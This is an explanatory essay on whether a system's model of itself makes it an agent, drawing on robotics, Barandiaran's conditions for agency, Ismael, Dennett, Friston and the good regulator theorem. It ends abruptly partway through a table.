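# Self-models and agency: why having a model of oneself does not make a system a single agent

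## Agents, self-models and boundaries

A self-model is a system's model of itself, such as its body, present state, abilities or likely next actions. Roboticists build self-models into machines, and neuroscientists look for them in brains. An agent is, roughly, a system that acts on its surroundings through its own activity and towards its own goals or norms. Some philosophers and AI researchers hold that an agent must have a model of the world that includes itself. Other researchers define agency without mentioning models.

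Suppose a robot arm stores an accurate plan of itself, including the length of each link and the range of each joint, but no controller ever reads it. The motors run through a fixed routine, and every movement would stay the same if someone deleted the plan or replaced it with the plan of a different arm. The robot might be an agent on other grounds, but the plan is no reason to think so, because it has no bearing on where the movements come from or what they are for.

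In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) filmed a robot arm at Columbia University with five depth cameras while it moved at random, then trained a small neural network on the recordings. The network takes a set of joint angles and a point in space, and returns the distance from that point to the surface of the arm. A planning program can then use the network to test poses without moving the arm. To touch a ball four centimetres across, the program starts from thousands of candidate sets of joint angles and adjusts them until the predicted distance to the ball falls to zero. The model is accurate to about one percent of the workspace, and the arm would miss the ball if the model were corrupted.

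Two arms can have equally good models of themselves while only the Columbia arm depends on its model for anything. Even the Columbia arm reaches for the ball because the experimenters gave it that task, and whether this stops it from being an agent depends on how we define agency.

### World model, self-model, boundary

A world model is internal structure that stands in for how a system's surroundings behave. Researchers set the bar at different heights. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model", ask only that a network represent the current state of the world. Their network turns an input into an internal state Z and computes its output from Z. Z contains a world model M if a simple function g can read M off from Z and the result agrees with a simple description of the world itself:

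φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

Here α is the observation that turns the world into an input (for example, a camera), f₁ is the part of the network that produces Z, and φ₁ maps the world directly to the simplified description. The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose M is its own position on a floor plan, so its world model is largely a self-model.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as a model that predicts the probability of each possible next state, to within a fixed error, for every state and action.

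A self-model is the part of a system's model that represents the system itself. Its contents vary with the system. For a robot arm, they are mostly shape and joint angles. For agents built on language models, *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) lists capabilities, the limits of the agent's knowledge, and uncertainty. A self-model always leaves something out because, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out, a fully detailed model of the agent would have to be as big as the agent and still fit inside it.

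A system can have a model without using it. It has a model if it contains states that correspond to a target under some mapping, whether or not anything depends on the correspondence. It uses the model if its actions depend on the correspondence, so that breaking the correspondence changes how well the system does. Li and colleagues give a mathematical example of a model that is present but unused. In their example, Z consists of two parts, Z₁ and Z₂. Z₁ contains the world model, but the network computes its output from Z₂ alone. The network therefore passes the test for containing a model, even though the model has no effect on its output.

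A boundary divides a system from its surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boundary* (2004) separates boundaries that rest on some physical discontinuity, such as the coastline of Britain, from those that people lay down by convention, such as the Mason–Dixon line between Maryland and Pennsylvania. A cell membrane has something that a coastline lacks, since the cell itself makes the membrane and repairs it. The casing of a robot arm is a perfectly real edge, but the arm does nothing to keep it up. (How far any boundary is independent of an observer is in dispute; Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the observer's choice always comes into it.)

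### The 2009 conditions for agency

Abel and colleagues treat the definition of agency in Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's *Defining Agency* (2009) as canonical. Barandiaran and colleagues complained that most earlier definitions relied on words like "sensing", "action" and "goal" without explaining them, and set out three conditions instead.

**Individuality.** The system must distinguish itself from its surroundings. A living cell does this by continually rebuilding the reactions and the membrane that make it one thing, whether or not anyone is observing it. A table, a pen and a lamp, by contrast, make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them.

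**Being the source of one's own activity.** Barandiaran and colleagues call this interactional asymmetry, and it is harder to pin down than it looks. Spending energy cannot be the test, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Statistical influence has trouble too: for nearly the whole way down, a person diving into the sea and a person falling off the cliff are physically much alike. Their answer turns on which side changes the terms of the interaction:

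dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)  
dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)  
Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The equations for S and E are symmetrical. The equation for p introduces an asymmetry, because in it the system itself changes some of the conditions in Q during some interval T. The diver's muscles, for example, replace standing on rock with falling through air, and gravity then pulls the diver down.

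A Parkinson's tremor comes from the person's own body, but we don't count it as something the person does. Barandiaran and colleagues attribute the difference to norms, meaning standards that belong to the system and that it can fail to meet. A bacterium can fail to find food, for example, whereas a planet cannot fail to obey the laws of motion. The standard belongs to the bacterium because the way it is built determines whether a chemical is food or poison for it. *Transforming Agency* (2024), which uses the same conditions to assess large language models, takes a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient as its model case.

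Barandiaran and colleagues sort five cases this way:

| Case | Marks itself off? | Source of the activity? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
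| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each verdict applies to an interaction, so the same creature can get a different verdict a minute later. A kitten that gets up and looks for milk would pass.

The conditions all rest on a single kind of organisation. In the full definition, an agent is a network of processes in which each one needs at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if left alone. The network also adjusts its exchanges with the environment in ways that help keep some of those processes going. Metabolism is the clearest example, though Barandiaran and colleagues allow for others, such as self-sustaining habits or patterns of brain activity.

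This definition of agency does not require an internal representation, so on this account a self-model is not necessary for agency. Barandiaran and colleagues say that minimal living systems already show individuality and norms without "propositional beliefs" or "motivations". They also note that the bacterium *E. coli* has no access to its own movement through space. It can detect only changes in sugar concentration. An observer could still describe the bacterium's chemistry as a model of the sugar gradient, but the definition does not need such a model. It would be an as-if model, one that an observer can consistently attribute to a system without showing that the system contains it as a working part.

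Barandiaran and colleagues observe that people usually call a robot an agent because its parts hold together mechanically and because its performance meets some standard that a designer or observer finds useful. They consider neither reason sufficient. By their account, the arm with the unread plan is not an agent, and neither is the Columbia arm, whose only norm in the ball task comes from the experimenters. Whether an arm reads its plan makes no difference to this result.

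### Necessary and sufficient

A condition is necessary for agency if every agent must meet it, and sufficient if everything that meets it is an agent. In the 2009 account, individuality is necessary but not sufficient, since the cell undergoing osmosis has it but is not an agent in that interaction. Being a living thing that must regulate its interactions with its surroundings is sufficient but not necessary, since non-living agents remain possible. Only the three conditions together are meant to be both necessary and sufficient.

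Other definitions do require a model. In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) require an agent to be able to build a world model, use it to work out the probable results of each available action, and reliably carry out the action with the highest expected utility. The model must include the agent's own place in the world, so the definition also requires a self-model. Their example is someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. Adlam and colleagues acknowledge that this definition excludes much that others call agency, such as that of thermostats, and say they are interested in the kind of agency people show when they deliberate.

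Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, in *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023), go further and call modelling the hallmark of agency. They define an agent as an information-processing system that models its surroundings with a view to its next interactions with them. "Modelling" can mean as little as sorting inputs into categories, so even four electrons might qualify as an agent. But they also say that storing information is not enough, because an agent has to organise the information and then use it. The robot's unread plan therefore does not count towards agency even under the definition that gives models the most weight.

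Richens and colleagues prove that agents of a particular class must have models of their environment. They consider systems that take a goal and choose actions in an environment that is finite, fully visible and governed by fixed probabilities. Suppose such a system achieves every goal in a large family, including goals with several steps, at a rate not too far below the best possible. Then anyone can recover the environment's transition probabilities from the system's choices by offering it pairs of alternative goals and seeing which it pursues. The longer the sequences of goals the system can handle, the more accurate the recovered model has to be. They also prove that systems that only pursue goals one step ahead need not have such a model.

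This result shows that every agent of this kind has a model, but it does not follow that everything with a model is an agent. Theorems in cybernetics about what a good regulator must contain don't establish the converse either. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem shows that a model exists in the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Their proof also does not identify any part of the model that represents the agent.

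Models without agents are easy to find. *World Models* (2018) describes a game-playing system with a large network that learns to predict the game and a small controller that learns to act using features from that network. Without the controller, the network could still predict the game just as well, but the system could not play it.

Having a model can still be weaker evidence that a system is an agent. If all agents had models and hardly anything else did, finding one would be strong evidence. The evidence is weaker the more common models are among things that are not agents, and by a loose enough standard they are very common.

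### Four questions

Claims about self-models and agency tend to run together four questions that can have different answers for the same system:

1. Does the system have a model of itself?
2. Does it use the model?
3. Does that use serve the system's own boundary?
4. Do the system's parts act as one?

For the arm with the unread plan, the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to the second is no. For the Columbia arm, both answers are yes, but the third question is harder to answer. Touching a ball does nothing for the arm's viability, which is how well it keeps itself in existence, measured either by survival or by staying within some set of states. The same network can also help the arm detect damage and adapt to it. That looks more like self-maintenance, though it may serve the people who want a working arm rather than the arm itself.

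The fourth question is about unified agency, meaning whether the parts act from one reconciled set of beliefs and aims. If two controllers share an accurate self-model of the arm, but one is set to reach for a ball on the left and the other for a ball on the right, the arm may reach neither, even though both controllers use the self-model correctly. Unified agency does not require one part to be in charge. Barandiaran and colleagues rule out a central controller that regulates by a fixed norm of its own, because such a part would act on the rest of the system like an outside constraint.

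The first three questions build on one another, since a system cannot use a model it lacks. The fourth does not depend on them, because a bacterium may well act as a single agent without having a self-model.

Models also go wrong in different ways, and three of them matter for agency:

- A **fragmented model** is really two or more partial models that guide different actions and that nothing reconciles. A robot's reaching program puts the forearm at 30 centimetres, and its collision checker puts it at 34.
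- A **stale model** was accurate once and has not followed a change in its target, though new data could correct it. The manufacturer's plan of a robot goes out of date when parts wear or a joint jams, an example from *Robots as Powerful Allies for the Study of Embodied Cognition* (2018).
- An **exhausted model** has no state or response left that covers what is happening, so updating within it cannot help. If the plan can record only joint angles and the forearm snaps in the middle, no set of angles describes the arm.

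These labels are descriptive, not an established taxonomy. They group work from robotics, neuroscience, theoretical biology and the theory of agents, where researchers mostly do not cite one another under these headings. Existing schemes divide the subject differently. For example, *Body models in humans, animals, and robots* (Hoffmann, 2020) sorts body models along six axes, including fixed or plastic and modular or holistic. The labels can also overlap. If an engineer measures the robot's worn forearm and corrects the reaching program but forgets the collision checker, the robot's self-model is stale in the collision checker and therefore fragmented.

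## The case for self-models as the mark of an agent

The robot arm with the unread plan rules out the simplest version of the criterion, that anything containing a self-model is an agent. In a better version, an agent is a system that guides its behaviour by a model in which it has located itself, and a system that looks purposeful but has no such model only resembles an agent. This is stricter than the 2009 conditions because it excludes the bacterium swimming towards sugar.

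### The termite colony and the ship

*Self-Organization and Self-Governance* (Ismael 2010) defends a view close to this one. One of its main examples is a termite colony, which builds elaborate structures, stores food and sends out foraging expeditions. Nothing is in charge of the colony, though it looks as if something must be. Each termite reacts in a fixed way to its immediate surroundings, unaware of what most of the others are doing, and together these reactions produce what the colony does. This is self-organisation, and Ismael thinks it should be our default explanation for coordinated behaviour in nature.

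Self-organising systems do use information about the whole. When food runs short, the cells of a slime mould release a chemical called cAMP, which makes the cells it reaches release more. A spiral pattern of concentration builds up, and the cells move towards the highest concentration and assemble at the centre. The pattern depends on all the cells together, and it steers each of them. Ismael allows that we could call such a pattern a distributed self-model. But a given concentration has a fixed effect on a cell, and there is no step in which the system collects the information, combines it with what it has stored and works out what to do.

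A ship that navigates by a chart does have this step, and Ismael calls such a system self-governing. "The ship" here means the vessel together with its crew, instruments and computers. Nobody aboard needs a picture of the whole, not even the captain. The loop runs like this:

1. Crew members take sightings and instrument readings.
2. They convert the readings into coordinates and mark the ship's position on the chart. The chart shows the coast and the waters as they are, wherever the ship happens to be.
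3. The officers, or a computer, compare that position with the destination and choose a direction.
4. They issue commands, which the crew turn into settings for the sails and rudder.
5. The ship moves, so the next readings are different, partly because of the last command. The crew correct the marked position and the process begins again.

Ismael describes the chart as the functional centre of the ship, because information comes together there and commands start there. The chart could be a sheet of paper or data spread across several computers. The self-model on it can be as simple as a dot with a heading.

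A chart showing every ship in a strait is little help in steering, though, if the crew cannot tell which dot is their own ship. The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was the shopper. Wotton (2024), in *The Philosopher and the Beetle*, uses this story to distinguish two ways of representing oneself. At first Perry had a true belief about a person who happened to be himself, but he searched the aisles for somebody else. The belief could lead him to deal with his own sack only once he connected it to himself.

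All this machinery lets a system change its responses quickly. Ismael calls the mapping from stimulus to response a system's response function. In a termite the function is more or less fixed. In an animal that learns by conditioning, it changes slowly, after repeated exposure. A ship can change its response function at once. Suppose two identical ships sight the same lighthouse at the same bearing. The one heading for the harbour behind it turns, while the one heading further up the coast holds its course. If the second ship gets a new destination, its crew will respond differently to the next sighting without retraining. Ismael argues that for anything that moves around freely, location changes too fast for conditioning to keep up, so the system has to represent its location explicitly.

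Self-governance also gives outsiders a place to intervene. If legislators want Walmart to stop selling bullets, they can order head office to do it and leave the rest to the company. An ant colony has no equivalent of a head office. But running everything through the self-governing loop would be slow and take a lot of resources, and most of what a body does, such as beating its heart, bypasses it.

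### Dennett's fiction and Ismael's reply

The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the termite colony to make the opposite point. In his view, explaining behaviour by beliefs and goals means taking an "intentional stance", which is justified when it helps predict what a system will do. We can take this stance towards an amoeba, a rampaging crowd or a person, and Dennett sees "no theoretically motivated threshold" between cases where the description is literally true and cases where it is only as-if. He treats the self in the same way. On his account, the brain produces a running story about an "I" who perceives, decides and acts. The story simplifies the description of a very complicated system, but many separate processes actually control that system, with nobody in charge of them.

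Ismael (2006), in *Saving the Baby*, agrees that the brain contains no inner ruler and no private theatre where one could sit and watch, but she denies that the self-model therefore does nothing. If each of the ship's officers has only part of the picture, the ship has no inner ruler either, yet the chart still guides it. Ismael (2014), in *On Being Someone*, adds that we should not expect to find the self among the neurons, just as we would not expect to meet a corporation in the halls of its headquarters. On her account, the self is a point of view that the whole system builds and occupies. The inner voice that says "I" is like a court's spokesperson, who announces the court's decision but is not an extra judge.

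To show where she and Dennett differ, Ismael compares three systems. In the first, information goes from the senses straight to separate motor systems, as in a termite colony. In the second, it goes onto a central map, through deliberation, and then to the motor systems. The third, which is her reading of Dennett, has the same map and deliberation, but the result never reaches the motor systems, which other processes control, so the self-model becomes what she calls an idle wheel.

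The difference between the last two is easy to write down. If the navigation cycles get shorter and shorter, the map and the ship end up influencing each other continuously. With M for the state of the map and V for the state of the vessel:

dM/dt = f(M, V)  
dV/dt = g(V, M)

In the idle version, the second equation becomes dV/dt = g(V). The first equation does not change, so the map can still track the vessel, but the vessel no longer depends on the map.

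This is a good reply to one of Dennett's arguments, because neuroscientists' failure to find a captain in the brain doesn't show that the brain has no working chart. But the reply doesn't establish which of the systems a human being is. The ship's chart controls the ship because Ismael set up the example that way. She thinks our own chart does something similar mainly because evolution rarely produces equipment that uses a lot of resources and brings no benefit. The story in our heads could still bring a benefit without steering anything, for instance by giving other people a simple account of what we are doing, and Dennett does think that we tell it to others.

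Behaviour does not establish whether a system is self-governing either. Ismael suggests that a self-governing system's responses can be more complex than its stimuli, whereas the complexity of an ant's winding path comes from the ground it crosses. In a note she concedes that this cannot serve as a positive test, partly because nobody has a neutral way to measure how complex a stimulus is.

Dennett may not hold the view Ismael attacks. She points out that he writes elsewhere that representing things to ourselves lets us be "self-governors" in a way no other creature can. She says she doesn't know how to reconcile these passages with what he says about termites. If the passages are his considered view, he and Ismael mostly agree about what self-models do and disagree about whether there is a line between real and as-if agents.

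Ismael's contrast between the colony and the ship identifies a real difference in mechanism, but a system can govern itself as the ship does and still fall short of agency. She counts missiles that navigate by onboard GPS as self-governing. Such a missile has a map, a position, a destination and a feedback loop, but somebody else chose the destination, and under the 2009 conditions it has no norm of its own. She describes self-governance as "at best a precursor" to the richer kind of mind that people have. She also allows for agents who deliberate but then act on their strongest appetite anyway, like a country with an ineffective government.

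### Minsky and Metzinger

In *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965), the AI researcher Marvin Minsky works out what it would mean for a system to have a model of itself. He starts by defining a model: A* is a model of A for an observer B to the extent that B can use A* to answer questions about A that B cares about. He warns that the definition becomes circular or ambiguous if B is left out.

A person has a model of the world, which includes a model of the person, M*. The person uses M* to answer ordinary questions such as "How tall am I?". Answering a broader question, such as "What kind of thing am I?", requires a general description of M*, which takes a further model, M**. Minsky uses this to explain why people believe that they have a mind as well as a body. M* has one part for physical matters and another for goals and social life, and people report this division when they describe themselves.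 He concludes that a strong conviction about one's own nature, in a person or a machine, is evidence only about the self-model. So a system's sincere claim to be an agent is evidence of what its self-model contains, and that model could be wrong.

For Minsky, a self-model is useful in practice for planning. A good problem-solver has to break a problem into parts and decide how much effort to spend on each. To do this, it needs some way to represent and analyse its own goals and resources.

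He also argues that a machine can contain a complete description of itself. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can print its own full description and still carry out other computations. This qualifies the point from *Embedded Agency* that a self-model always leaves something out. A program can store all its own instructions, but it cannot analyse everything it is doing at every step as it runs, because it would never get past the first step.

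The philosopher Thomas Metzinger agrees with Dennett about whether selves exist and with Ismael about what self-models do. Metzinger (2008) writes in *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity* that "no such things as selves exist in the world." He thinks the experience of being a self does exist, and that it arises when the brain activates a model of the whole organism. He compares waking up to a computer booting, because the organism switches on its self-model when it needs to coordinate its senses and movements and control its body as a whole.

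Some of his evidence concerns the experience. A patient called Philip, who had lost his left arm, had felt for years that it was still there but paralysed. The neuroscientist Vilayanur Ramachandran had him put his right hand beside a mirror, so that its reflection appeared where the left hand would have been, and try to move both hands together. Philip felt the missing arm move. When he closed his eyes, it felt frozen again. The experiment shows that what people experience as part of themselves and under their control depends on a model that can be badly wrong about the body. It is weaker evidence about agency, since there was no left arm to control.

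A robot makes the case for control better. Metzinger describes a four-legged machine, built by Bongard and colleagues, that works out the shape of its own body:

1. It makes a random movement and records what its sensors register.
2. It generates 15 candidate models of its body that might explain the readings.
3. It picks the movement about whose outcome the candidates disagree most, carries it out, and uses the result to improve them.
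4. Once the candidates converge, it uses the most accurate one to find a way of walking.

When the experimenters removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and learned to limp. Metzinger calls control through a single model of the whole system the "decisive first step towards becoming an autonomous agent". That seems about right if we treat it as only a first step, since the robot needs its model in order to limp, but its builders decided that it should walk.

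### Active inference

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience on which living things perceive and act so as to avoid surprise. Surprise has a technical meaning here:

surprise = −ln P(o | m)

where o is what the system senses and m is its generative model, a model of how the causes in the world produce its sensations. An improbable sensation has high surprise. Being out of water is very surprising for a fish in this sense, whatever the fish may feel about it.

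Friston (2018), in *Am I Self-Conscious?*, argues that anything which keeps returning to its characteristic states must keep surprise low, and that we can therefore describe it as gathering evidence for its own existence. This applies to a virus as much as to a person, so it can't be what distinguishes agents. The distinguishing feature, he proposes, is a "temporally thick" model, one that covers the past and the future. Because the effects of an action come after it, a system can only infer them if it has a model of what happens next. It can then compare the actions open to it by their expected surprise:

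expected surprise of action a = E[−ln P(o′ | m)]

Here the average runs over the sensations o′ that the model predicts would follow action a. Friston calls systems with such models agents. He contrasts a virus, which responds adaptively in the present, with a vegan, who can think about what to do next. He regards natural selection as a kind of inference but not as an agent, because it selects among competing organisms that already exist rather than among futures that it simulates within itself.

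So the self-model gives a system foresight about its own actions, which makes this version of the criterion quite demanding. Friston's argument for it is less convincing than the idea itself. He reasons that systems with thick models must choose actions that minimise expected surprise, because otherwise they could not exist. At most, this would show that a lasting system behaves as if it were choosing that way. To show that it really compares possible futures, someone would have to find the comparison inside it and show that its actions depend on the result.

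Later work in the same tradition is more careful about this. In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) write that some systems "can be described as inferring their own actions", which gives them "apparent autonomy or agency". They call these systems strange particles. A particle is anything with a statistical boundary around it. A strange particle's actions do not directly affect its internal states, so it has to infer those actions from what it senses.

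Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024), in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, take up the earlier paper's example of a fish. To an observer, the fish appears to be searching for food, but according to its own beliefs, it is being carried through the water and food reaches its mouth by luck. It has beliefs about its movements but none about the link between its internal states and those movements. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa argue that a system needs a second layer of beliefs, about its own beliefs, to represent that link, and they propose that a sense of agency consists of this second layer. The proposal is theoretical, but if it is right, this richer self-model is the mark of a system that takes itself to be an agent. The fish already acts in their minimal sense, because its movements depend on its internal states.

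Wotton, drawing on the closely related theory of predictive processing, attributes self-models more widely. An animal that scratches itself uses information about its own body to guide an action on that body. Even bending an elbow works this way. If using information this way is enough for a self-model, then every agent with this architecture has one, including beetles. But when Wotton considers a coffee mug with the words "this coffee mug" printed on it, he rules it out partly because a mug isn't an agent. That is reasonable in a thesis about self-representation, but it means we can't then use this kind of self-model to identify agents.

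### Surviving in hostile surroundings

Another argument for the importance of a self starts from environments where opponents adapt. A prey animal with a fixed escape routine will eventually meet a predator that has learned the routine. To survive, a system must keep adapting too, and working out how takes time and energy it could have used elsewhere. Something has to determine which problems are worth the effort. According to the argument, this requires a self that uses its own resources and stands to lose if they go to the wrong problems. Robust agency would therefore need an actively maintained self, a continuing process that keeps the system distinct from its surroundings. This process can outlast any particular form of the body, as when a caterpillar becomes a butterfly.

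For AI, the argument implies that a system needs such a self if it must keep adapting to a changing world over long periods, but not if it only plays a single game. This is speculative, and people could instead maintain the system and set its priorities for it. A Go program faces an opponent trying to exploit its weaknesses, and its designers can decide how long it spends on each move. It is an open question whether such outside support would still be enough in a much less predictable environment.

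Even if the argument succeeds, it supports self-maintenance, not self-modelling. A bacterium keeps its internal ion concentrations within limits and rebuilds its membrane, and on the 2009 account it does so without representing itself. To extend the argument to self-modelling, we would need a reason why a system cannot protect itself in hostile surroundings without a model of what it is protecting. Ismael's point about flexibility might supply that reason for animals that move quickly through varied terrain, but it would not cover everything that has enemies.

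### Presence or place in the loop

We can test which part of these accounts explains agency by keeping the self-model just as accurate but stopping it from influencing action.

| Account | What the self-model contributes | What remains after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Ismael's ship | A position from which to choose a course | A correct chart on a ship that ignores it |
| Minsky's problem-solver | A record of goals and resources for planning | A machine that can describe its abilities but divides its effort by a fixed rule |
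| Metzinger's robot example | A body model for finding a way to walk | A correct model of the damaged leg, and a gait meant for four whole ones |
| Friston's agent | Predictions of what its own actions would lead to | Simulated futures that make no difference to its reflexes |

In every case the system keeps its self-model but loses the ability that was supposed to make it an agent. That ability depends on the model's place in a control loop. Simply having a model would be enough for agency only on the broadest reading of active inference, in which anything that persists can count as modelling its surroundings, and Friston himself does not call all of those things agents.

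## Why having a model is too easy

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) offers a proof that every good controller has a model, but it defines "model" so broadly that having one, in this sense, tells us very little about a system. Conant and Ashby, who studied control in machines and animals, concluded that engineers no longer had a choice about whether to build models. They also concluded that a brain that keeps its owner alive must learn by forming models of its environment. Psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists still cite the theorem for this.

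### The good regulator theorem

The theorem concerns three variables:

- S is the state of the system that needs regulating.
- R is the regulator's response.
- Z is the outcome, which S and R determine together: Z = f(R, S).

For a house, S could be the outdoor temperature, R the number of degrees the heating adds, and Z the temperature indoors. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome:

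H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy measures how scattered the outcomes are, and it is zero when the outcome is always the same. Heating that adds 20 degrees on a 0-degree day and 10 degrees on a 10-degree day keeps the house at 20, so H(Z) = 0. Heating that always keeps the house at 35 also gives H(Z) = 0, because entropy doesn't depend on whether anybody wants the outcome.

The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator responds according to a mapping from S to R. In other words, its response is a deterministic function of the system's state. The proof runs as follows:

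1. Take a regulator with the lowest possible H(Z). Suppose that in some state it sometimes gives response r₁, which leads to outcome z₁, and sometimes r₂, which leads to a different outcome z₂.
2. Move a little probability from one response to the other, in whichever direction makes p(z₁) and p(z₂) more unequal. This lowers the entropy.
3. The entropy was already as low as possible, so the supposition must be false. In any given state, all the responses an optimal regulator uses lead to the same outcome.
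4. For each state, keep one of those responses and drop the rest. The outcomes stay the same, and the response is now a function of the state.

A regulator can be optimal without taking the last step. If a house has a gas boiler and an electric heater that can each add ten degrees, a controller could choose between them by tossing a coin and still be optimal. Conant and Ashby accept this and call such regulators "unnecessarily complex". Thobani points out in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that the proof therefore shows only that, if an optimal regulator exists, some optimal regulator is a function of the state. He adds that a noise-free regulator may not be the simplest to build.

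A function of the state can also discard any amount of information about the state. Thobani imagines a golfer on a green that slopes so the ball always rolls into the hole. S is the location of the hole, R is the angle of the putter, which can be anywhere from 60 to 120 degrees, and Z is whether the ball goes in. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is an optimal regulator, and its angle is a function of the hole's location because a constant function still counts as a function. By the theorem's standard, the putter is a model of the hole's location, even though its angle would be the same wherever the hole was.

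Conant and Ashby saw the risk. They consider many things people call models, from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to a subway map, and find no natural boundary between models and everything else. They write that it might seem possible to "make practically any assertion one likes" true, including their own title, by adjusting the definitions. They still thought their definition picked out a case worth stating. The putter example suggests that their definition is too broad to support what they went on to say about brains.

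### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, says that the original Good Regulator paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" he has seen in mathematics. He objects to its weak notion of a model and to its proof, which lets the regulator respond directly to S. A regulator that has perfect information about S has nothing to infer, and it could copy S as its output and still count as a model.

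His first repair gives the regulator only indirect evidence, X, such as frost on a window. He also replaces low entropy with high expected utility, so that it matters which outcome occurs. The simplest optimal regulator then responds according to P(S | X), the probability of each state given the evidence. It behaves as if it first estimated the state and then chose a response, but it could be a table that maps frost patterns directly to heater settings. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* notes that neither the original theorem nor this version implies anything about the system's internal structure.

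Wentworth adds a memory to get a model inside the regulator. Suppose a ship's crew survey a strait by day and can keep only a short record of what they see. At night the owner names a harbour, and they must set a course using only the record and the order. A single bearing would be enough if the owner always named the same harbour, but if the owner might name any harbour, the crew need to keep everything they learned about the strait.

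Here X is the survey, M the record, Y the order and R the course. Wentworth's result needs four conditions:

1. The regulator makes the best possible decisions, measured by expected utility.
2. Information arrives in at least two rounds, and the regulator has to keep what it needs from the first round until it decides.
3. Storage is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as it can without making worse decisions.
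4. The later information can set many different tasks. Whenever two surveys support different probabilities for S, there is some order for which they call for different courses.

Under these conditions, the records of two surveys x₁ and x₂ match exactly when the surveys support the same probabilities:

M(x₁) = M(x₂) if and only if P(S | x₁) = P(S | x₂)

If the two surveys give different probabilities for S, some order would require a different course after each survey, so the records must differ. If they give the same probabilities, the best course is the same for every order, and a record that distinguished the surveys would waste storage. M is therefore an encoding of the probability distribution over S.

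This is a much fuller model, because the regulator stores it and has to use it to choose an action. But the conditions are strict, and few real systems are exactly optimal or store exactly the minimum. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* objects that results like this are nearly trivial. A probability distribution is the smallest summary of evidence that loses nothing relevant to the outcomes, so requiring the smallest sufficient record amounts to requiring the distribution. For a single task, it is enough to model how good each option would be. Wentworth replied that he fully agreed about the original theorem and at least somewhat about his own.

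Although Wentworth's proof is easy, it identifies a plausible reason for storing a model: the system has limited memory and does not know which task is coming. But Wentworth starts from a regulator that already pursues some measure of success and derives the model from that. The model also does not have to include the regulator itself unless the regulator's state is part of S.

Others are still looking for a version with weaker assumptions. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) measures the complexity of the world's output by the length of the shortest program that could produce it. In general, simple output under regulation does not guarantee that the regulator shares any information with the world. On the sloped green, for example, the output is as simple as possible because the ball goes in every time, but the putter has no effect on the result.

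### The internal model principle

In the 1970s, control engineers developed a more rigorous relative of the theorem, called the internal model principle. A car's cruise control illustrates the idea. When climbing a long hill, the car needs a constant amount of extra throttle to hold its speed. If the controller sets the throttle only in proportion to the current error in speed, zero error means no extra throttle, so the car always runs a little slow. An integrator, which adds up past errors, fixes this because its output stays constant once the error reaches zero, keeping the throttle open.

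An integrator with zero input puts out a constant, and the pull of a steady hill is also constant. The principle generalises this. To remove the error completely, a controller must contain something that generates the same kind of signal as the one it has to follow or cancel. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* gives a short proof for the linear case, where the signal appears as a factor in the equation for the control loop.

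Thobani examines a more general version by the control theorist W. Wonham. It divides the world into an exosystem, which causes disturbances, a plant, which needs to stay in a good state, and a controller. For the cruise control, these are the hill, the car and the control unit. The version makes four assumptions:

1. The exosystem's state determines the states of the controller and the plant.
2. While regulation is perfect, anyone with the full sequence of controller states could work out the state in which the exosystem started.
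3. The system stays in a set of good states, at least in the long run.
4. While the system is in a good state, the controller's next state depends only on its current state.

The controller's state is therefore an injective function of the exosystem's state, so different exosystem states always go with different controller states. The controller then runs through its states in step with the exosystem, without correction at each moment. This standard is stricter than Conant and Ashby's. The fixed putter fails it if the hole can move, because the putter has the same angle for every hole location.

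Even so, Thobani gives an example in which a bicycle's suspension spring passes. The exosystem is the ground under the front wheel, described by its height and its change in height from one moment to the next. The plant is the bicycle's frame, and regulation is perfect when the bicycle is level. Thobani stipulates that the change in height halves at each step until it falls below 0.1, and then becomes zero. Starting from 0.8, it goes 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0. Higher ground pushes the spring harder and shortens it, so each height has its own spring length, and the length changes by a regular rule because the ground does. Once the ground is flat, the spring's length stays the same, and all four assumptions hold.

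The spring's length matches the height of the ground only because the ground is pushing on the spring. No part of the suspension uses this match to control its behavior. Someone who knew the spring well could read the ground's present height from the spring's length, but lifting the wheel off the ground would end the match immediately.

We could try to exclude the spring by requiring that the exosystem has no causal effect on the controller during perfect regulation. Thobani replies that people who cite the principle in support of models in the brain do not usually check whether this requirement is met. He also gives a counterexample, involving a rock on a beach, that meets the stricter requirement.

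Waves reach the beach at regular intervals, alternating between high and low. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock up the beach, out of reach of the others, and if it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. In either case, the rock never moves again. The rock also contains a clock, perhaps a reliable pattern of radioactive emissions, that is in a different state at every moment.

| First wave | Where the rock stays | Waves at times 0, 2, 4… | Waves at times 1, 3, 5… |
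|---|---|---|---|
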